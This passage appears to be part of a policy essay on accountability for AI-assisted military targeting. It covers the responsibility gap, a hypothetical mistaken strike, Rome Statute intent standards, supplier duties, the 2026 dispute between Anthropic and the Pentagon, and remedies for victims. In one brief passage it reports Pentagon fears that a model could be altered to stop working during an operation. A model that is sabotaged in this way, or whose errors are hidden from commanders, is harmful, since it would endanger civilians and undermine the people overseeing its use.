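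The closest public efforts to a predictive map record damage after it has happened. UNIDIR describes a five-person unit of the UN's human rights monitors in Kyiv, with one analyst for energy and another for health and education, that logs attacks by place, weapon and type of infrastructure. Airwars has begun to tag damage to water stations, schools and power installations in its casualty records. Records from a tracking group that Ukraine's army set up in 2018 showed that certain mortars caused a disproportionate number of civilian casualties, partly because officers needed less senior approval to fire them than to fire other artillery. The army then required approval from a higher level. This example is good evidence for keeping records, but it doesn't show that a predictive map would work.

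The main danger of mapping which substations keep a city's water running is that an attacker could use the map to cut the water off. A government under attack has good reason to withhold this information from its enemy, and aid organisations may hesitate to share it. A neutral body could hold the map and answer questions about particular sites, but an attacker would be reluctant to ask because the question would reveal the target. Attackers would probably have to build their own maps from satellite images and pre-war records, which become outdated as residents improvise new supplies. Developers could at least test the method on past blackouts, for example by checking whether records from January 2025 would have shown that a strike on the Rabak plant would stop the water pumps.

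## Who is responsible when a decision is wrong

When an attacker mistakes apples for rockets, or cuts the power to a town's water pumps, people, states and suppliers may be responsible in different ways. A person is morally responsible if others can fairly blame them. Criminal responsibility requires proof that someone committed a defined crime, usually with a particular state of mind. A state is responsible for its armed forces' breaches of international law and owes compensation for the damage. A supplier's responsibility comes mainly from its contracts and from national laws on complicity and defective products.

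### The responsibility gap

People have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that this is unfair when the machine learns, because neither can predict its behaviour. Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines and would therefore face harms for which it could hold nobody responsible.

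*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) applies a similar argument to war. If an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime, its programmers did not choose that act, because they built the weapon to make its own choices. The commander would have to answer for "actions over which they had no control" (Sparrow, quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*), and nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

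Decision support seems to avoid this problem, because a named person approved the attack. But the argument can be adapted:

1. People deserve blame for a mistaken killing only if they knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake.
2. The commander could not have known that the software's advice was wrong.
3. Nobody else decided to attack.
4. Therefore nobody deserves blame.

People who could not have detected an error may still be to blame for the risk they took. A driver who hits a cyclist in thick fog may have had no chance of seeing him, but still deserves blame for driving at 100 kilometres an hour. A commander may be unable to tell that a particular score from a targeting system is wrong, yet know that nobody has checked it or that the software often errs in farming country. The duty to verify targets includes a duty to seek missing information. Sari and Evans (2026) argue in *The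 military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that people who delegate a task to a machine keep their legal duties, and that relying on outputs they cannot assess may itself breach those duties.

The third premise covers only the final approval and leaves out the decisions of other people, who chose the training data, set the threshold and decided how many files an officer must clear in a shift. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. This reply works well if investigators can establish who did what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that doing so becomes harder as systems grow more complex.

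Some mistakes will be nobody's fault. An army might test its software well, confirm a target through an independent source and still be fooled by a good decoy. Human informants have always misled careful armies too. The victims' families would have a strong claim to an explanation and to help, but it would be unfair to blame someone who was not at fault. It is more worrying when a force divides the work so finely that nobody knows enough to be blamed, because the people who organised it that way could have organised it differently.

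### Four people and one mistaken strike

Suppose investigators find that the cold store held only apples and that the bomb killed two packers. The developer's tests had shown that the model mistook one in three farm stores for a depot. The company printed this figure in an appendix to the manual but put no warning beside the score on the screen. The analyst suspected that the building held apples, asked for a drone pass and wrote "crop storage not ruled out" in the file. The reviewer, who prepares files for the commander, learned that no drone was free until the next evening. The reviewer cancelled the request and deleted the note to keep the file to one page. The commander saw a score of 0.83, asked no questions and approved the strike, although it could have waited a day.

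The analyst deserves little blame, and none if nobody told them about the cancellation. The reviewer probably deserves the most, because they knew of a specific doubt and hid it from the one person who could act on it. The commander didn't know about the note, but could see that the page contained no evidence independent of the software and had a day to get some. That is negligence, and it would be worse if the commander had also imposed the one-page limit. The developer's staff disclosed the problem, but in a place where they could expect few officers to read it.

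Blaming one of the four does not reduce any blame the others deserve. The developer's poor warning doesn't make the reviewer's deletion any less serious, and the packers' families could reasonably blame both.

If the reviewer had left the note in the file, the commander would have known that the building might hold only apples, and signing without checking would have been reckless. Removing warnings can therefore protect a commander from prosecution, which gives a force that designs its own screens and forms an incentive to remove them. Investigators should ask who removed a warning as well as who read it.

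### What a war crime requires

The war crimes listed in Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), include "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians or civilian objects. In international conflicts, they also include launching an attack knowing that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm. The word "clearly" makes this crime narrower than the ordinary rule of proportionality.

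Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have generally taken this to exclude recklessness, where someone knows only that the consequence may occur. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a broader standard in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

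The table applies these standards to the commander who ordered the strike on the cold store.

| What the commander believed | Did the state break the law? | War crime under the Rome Statute? | War crime where recklessness is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It held rockets, after every feasible check | Probably not | No | No |
| It held rockets, but an easy check was skipped | Yes | No | No |
| It might well hold only apples, and nobody checked | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
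| It held only apples | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An honest but careless mistake can leave the state responsible while no one is convicted. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required intent or knowledge. The state's duty to verify targets concerns what its forces did, so good faith is no defence if they skipped a feasible check. The state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because its officers chose to use it.

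The choice of standard matters for the UN mission's finding on Minab, which relied on recklessness. The mission identified the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which is not a separate crime in the Rome Statute. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute argues that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo adds that the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny intent or conscious acceptance of the risk. Conscious acceptance is plausible if commanders bypassed warnings, but planners who trusted an old record would not have intended to attack civilians.

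Large numbers of strikes make it harder to say what a commander knew. Suppose a commander approves 200 strikes from a list on which one person in ten is a civilian, the error rate that officers reported for Lavender. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 targets are fighters is less than one in a billion. The commander therefore knows that some strikes will hit civilians, but expects any particular target to be a fighter. A prosecutor could argue that these deaths will occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence could reply that the commander never directed an attack at anyone known to be a civilian. It is uncertain which argument would succeed.

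### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control. They must have known, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that those forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This standard is easier to meet than intent, but it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Software is not a subordinate in this sense, and an officer who made an honest mistake has not committed a crime for which the commander could be held responsible.

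The article is most useful against a commander who ignores a pattern. If logs show a shift approving strikes on people its own files identify as civilians, the commander should know that crimes are occurring. Approvals within two seconds are weaker evidence because they suggest carelessness more than crime, but they give a commander good reason to investigate.

### What suppliers owe

Sari and Evans write that the law of armed conflict does not oblige industry to make products that comply with it. A company could spend years on a system that its government then cannot lawfully use. They want Britain's Ministry of Defence to tell companies early what the law requires, and complain that the ministry's main guidance devotes almost 50 paragraphs to the ethics of AI and only three to legal matters.

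Suppliers can still commit crimes. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. He knew what the chemicals were for. The seller of a general-purpose language model usually knows much less about any particular attack, so a similar case would be difficult to prove.

Civil claims are difficult too. American courts often shield contractors that build equipment to the government's specifications, provided they disclose any dangers they know about but the government does not. Such warnings also affect the buyer's responsibility. If a supplier tells an army that a model is unreliable at classifying farm buildings, a commander who knows this and relies on the model anyway is closer to recklessness.

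### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, gave such a warning and refused to remove two limits from its contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

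Anthropic still allowed the military to use Claude for decision support. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's existing uses of the model. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also accepted partially autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be necessary.

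On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it on security grounds, or might compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

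The government's main argument is that a private company should not control what the armed forces may lawfully do. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it stopped working during an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pentagon officials cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

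Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. It could not technically enforce its contractual limits or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Courts have split over two government designations of Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain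 risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it.

The two rulings disagree less about the facts than their results suggest. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, while the appeals judges were concerned with later versions, which Anthropic trains and the Pentagon would eventually need. For the majority, the legal definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

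The government is right that elected leaders and the officers they appoint should make military decisions. But this doesn't give them a right to any company's product on whatever terms they choose, and the Pentagon could have bought another model without calling Anthropic a security risk. The appeals majority's best answer is that contractors had also built Claude into their work, and examining every use would have been slow and uncertain.

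Critics also object that Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision support, so Claude could help choose a target as long as a person approved the strike. Villar argues that armed forces use that approval to make controversial targeting systems look legitimate. According to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026), Amodei later said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran. He said that even if Claude had played a part in the Minab school strike, this would not have crossed the company's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude".

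That reading of Anthropic's limits may be correct, but it leaves open how much the human relied on the software. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, its recommendations are safe only when people check them properly, and neither limit requires that. Anthropic could fairly answer that it can't supervise classified operations, but a supplier's contract could still require independent checks and reports of serious errors.

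The ICRC asks technology companies to assess how armed forces might use their products, avoid contributing to violations of IHL and reduce the risks to civilians. It also warns them that, although companies and their staff are normally civilian, a data centre can become a military objective if a warring party relies on it, and employees can lose their protection through certain activities.

### What victims can obtain

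Families usually need the truth before they can seek anything else. Amnesty International USA reports that in March the White House promised a full public report on Minab. By June the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation. It was still unpublished in October. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026) cites officials as saying that the government knew within hours that its forces were responsible. If so, the secrecy was not due to difficulty in identifying whose missile it was.

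In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan proposes that a system's logs should link each stage, from data collection to use, to named people with the power to act. In the cold store case, such a log would show who deleted the analyst's note. It would help the packers' families only if the force let an independent investigator read it.

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires states to pay compensation for violations, as does an older rule in the 1907 Hague Convention, which binds the United States. But governments generally bring these claims against each other, and individuals rarely have a court in which to bring them. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped to build the ship's combat system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because the law bars suits over combat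 activities. Iran sued separately at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting liability. Iran would find it harder to sue over Minab, since the United States has withdrawn from a treaty on which Iran's airliner case partly relied.

Armed forces also make voluntary payments, often small ones. After an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the US military offered $6,000 for each death. It disciplined 16 service members but prosecuted none, saying they had not intended to attack a hospital.

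Prosecutions over Minab face similar obstacles. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over the war, but that would expose its own officials to investigation. The Geneva Conventions oblige every state to prosecute grave breaches, wherever they occur, but the most important evidence is in the Pentagon's files. American military law punishes neglect of duty without proof of intent to harm civilians. For a planner who skipped an easy check, this charge would fit better than a war crimes charge, but the penalties are much lighter and the armed forces would decide whether to prosecute.
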